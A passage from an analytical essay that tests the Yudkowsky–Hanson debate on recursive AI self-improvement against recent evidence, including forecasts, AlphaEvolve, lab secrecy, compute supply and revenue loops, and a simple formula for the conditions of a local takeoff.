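| Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* | A naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path |
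| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance, before 2029, of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert; full automation most likely around 2040 |
| Naam | Very rapid progress, but no sudden explosion any time soon |

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished Naam's essay, doubts that an intelligence explosion would matter as much as people think. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) argues that safety discussions concentrate too much on this one event. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. But an explosion would matter a great deal to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because fast compounding would turn a small lead into a large one.

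### Does any model improve itself?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In 2008, Yudkowsky took it to be a single AI, with recursion beginning when someone gave it the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". No leading developer is known to work this way. A model writes code, designs experiments and watches training runs, and its developer uses the results to train a different model, leaving the first model's weights unchanged.

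This makes the loop much slower than the one Yudkowsky described. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. A company can make smaller improvements more often, for example by adding a later stage of training or speeding up the code that runs a model, but a new generation still takes months. The division of labour is close to Drexler's picture, in which most improvement happens at a development centre rather than inside the product. However, general models now do many of the research jobs he assigned to specialist systems in 2019.

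AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, came closer to self-improvement in the old sense. It used Gemini models to write and test programs, and it sped up one of the calculations in Gemini's own training by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of the work, which is Engelbart's problem again. AlphaEvolve also suggested a change to the design of Google's AI chips.

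In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario could still happen if a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, replaces language models. The evidence from today's developers is of little use in judging that possibility, because their loop depends on very large data centres.

### Inside a few companies

The 2008 argument about Engelbart gives a way to ask how much of the loop a company contains. If a company produces a share s of the progress it relies on, and AI makes its own research m times as fast, its overall pace becomes

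s × m + (1 − s).

Engelbart's laboratory produced such a small share, s, of the progress it relied on that even much better tools would barely have changed the total. If Anthropic progressed 1.8 times as fast only because its own research had doubled in speed, it would have to be producing 80% of the progress it relies on. A smaller share would be enough if its research had sped up by more than that, or if AI had also accelerated everyone else's. Some of the gain may be general, since METR's figure for all developers together is 1.4, but METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

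Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes it has methods that its competitors lack but could use. This secrecy is what Yudkowsky expected of leaders. But he also expected improvements to be hard to transfer between AIs of different designs, so the belief that competitors could use these methods fits Hanson's expectations instead.

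Lambert sees two or perhaps three laboratories turning into an oligopoly, with sole access to the best models and the money to build the next ones. A company's researchers can also use a new model before its customers can, which gives the company a head start. A few months' head start matters little if the loop is weak, but if the loop is strong, it could begin to open the wide gap that Yudkowsky predicted.

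Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in the summer of 2026 people at these companies still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. People also take knowledge with them when they change companies. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to use the system on its own designs first. Google is supplying some of Discovery Loop's money and computing power, although the two may become competitors.

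### Through suppliers and customers

The software part of the loop may run inside a single company, but the rest does not. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in late 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies build much of that capacity and rent it to the two labs. Those companies in turn depend on chip factories, power stations and lenders.

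Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a loop that customers pay for. Better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys computing power, and the computing power is used to make better models. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The loop depends on millions of ordinary purchases and would stop if customers no longer found the models worth the price.

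Hanson had expected something like this, in which AI companies, their suppliers and their customers all grow together. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have since made a related argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less through research. But companies that grow together don't necessarily share the gains equally. The power company that supplies a data centre earns more when AI improves, but doesn't learn how to build a better model. Hanson expected many competing developers to gain that knowledge too, but at the frontier only a few do.

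The stronger the narrower loop is, the less a company depends on this wider one. If α × r is above 1, a developer could keep speeding up on the chips it already has. It could then do without new suppliers, new customers and other people's research for as long as the gains lasted, which is the condition for a local takeoff. If AI adds as little to research as OpenAI's count of experiments implies, each doubling would take the developer about two-thirds longer than the last. It could keep up its pace only by buying more chips, which would require outside money and factories.
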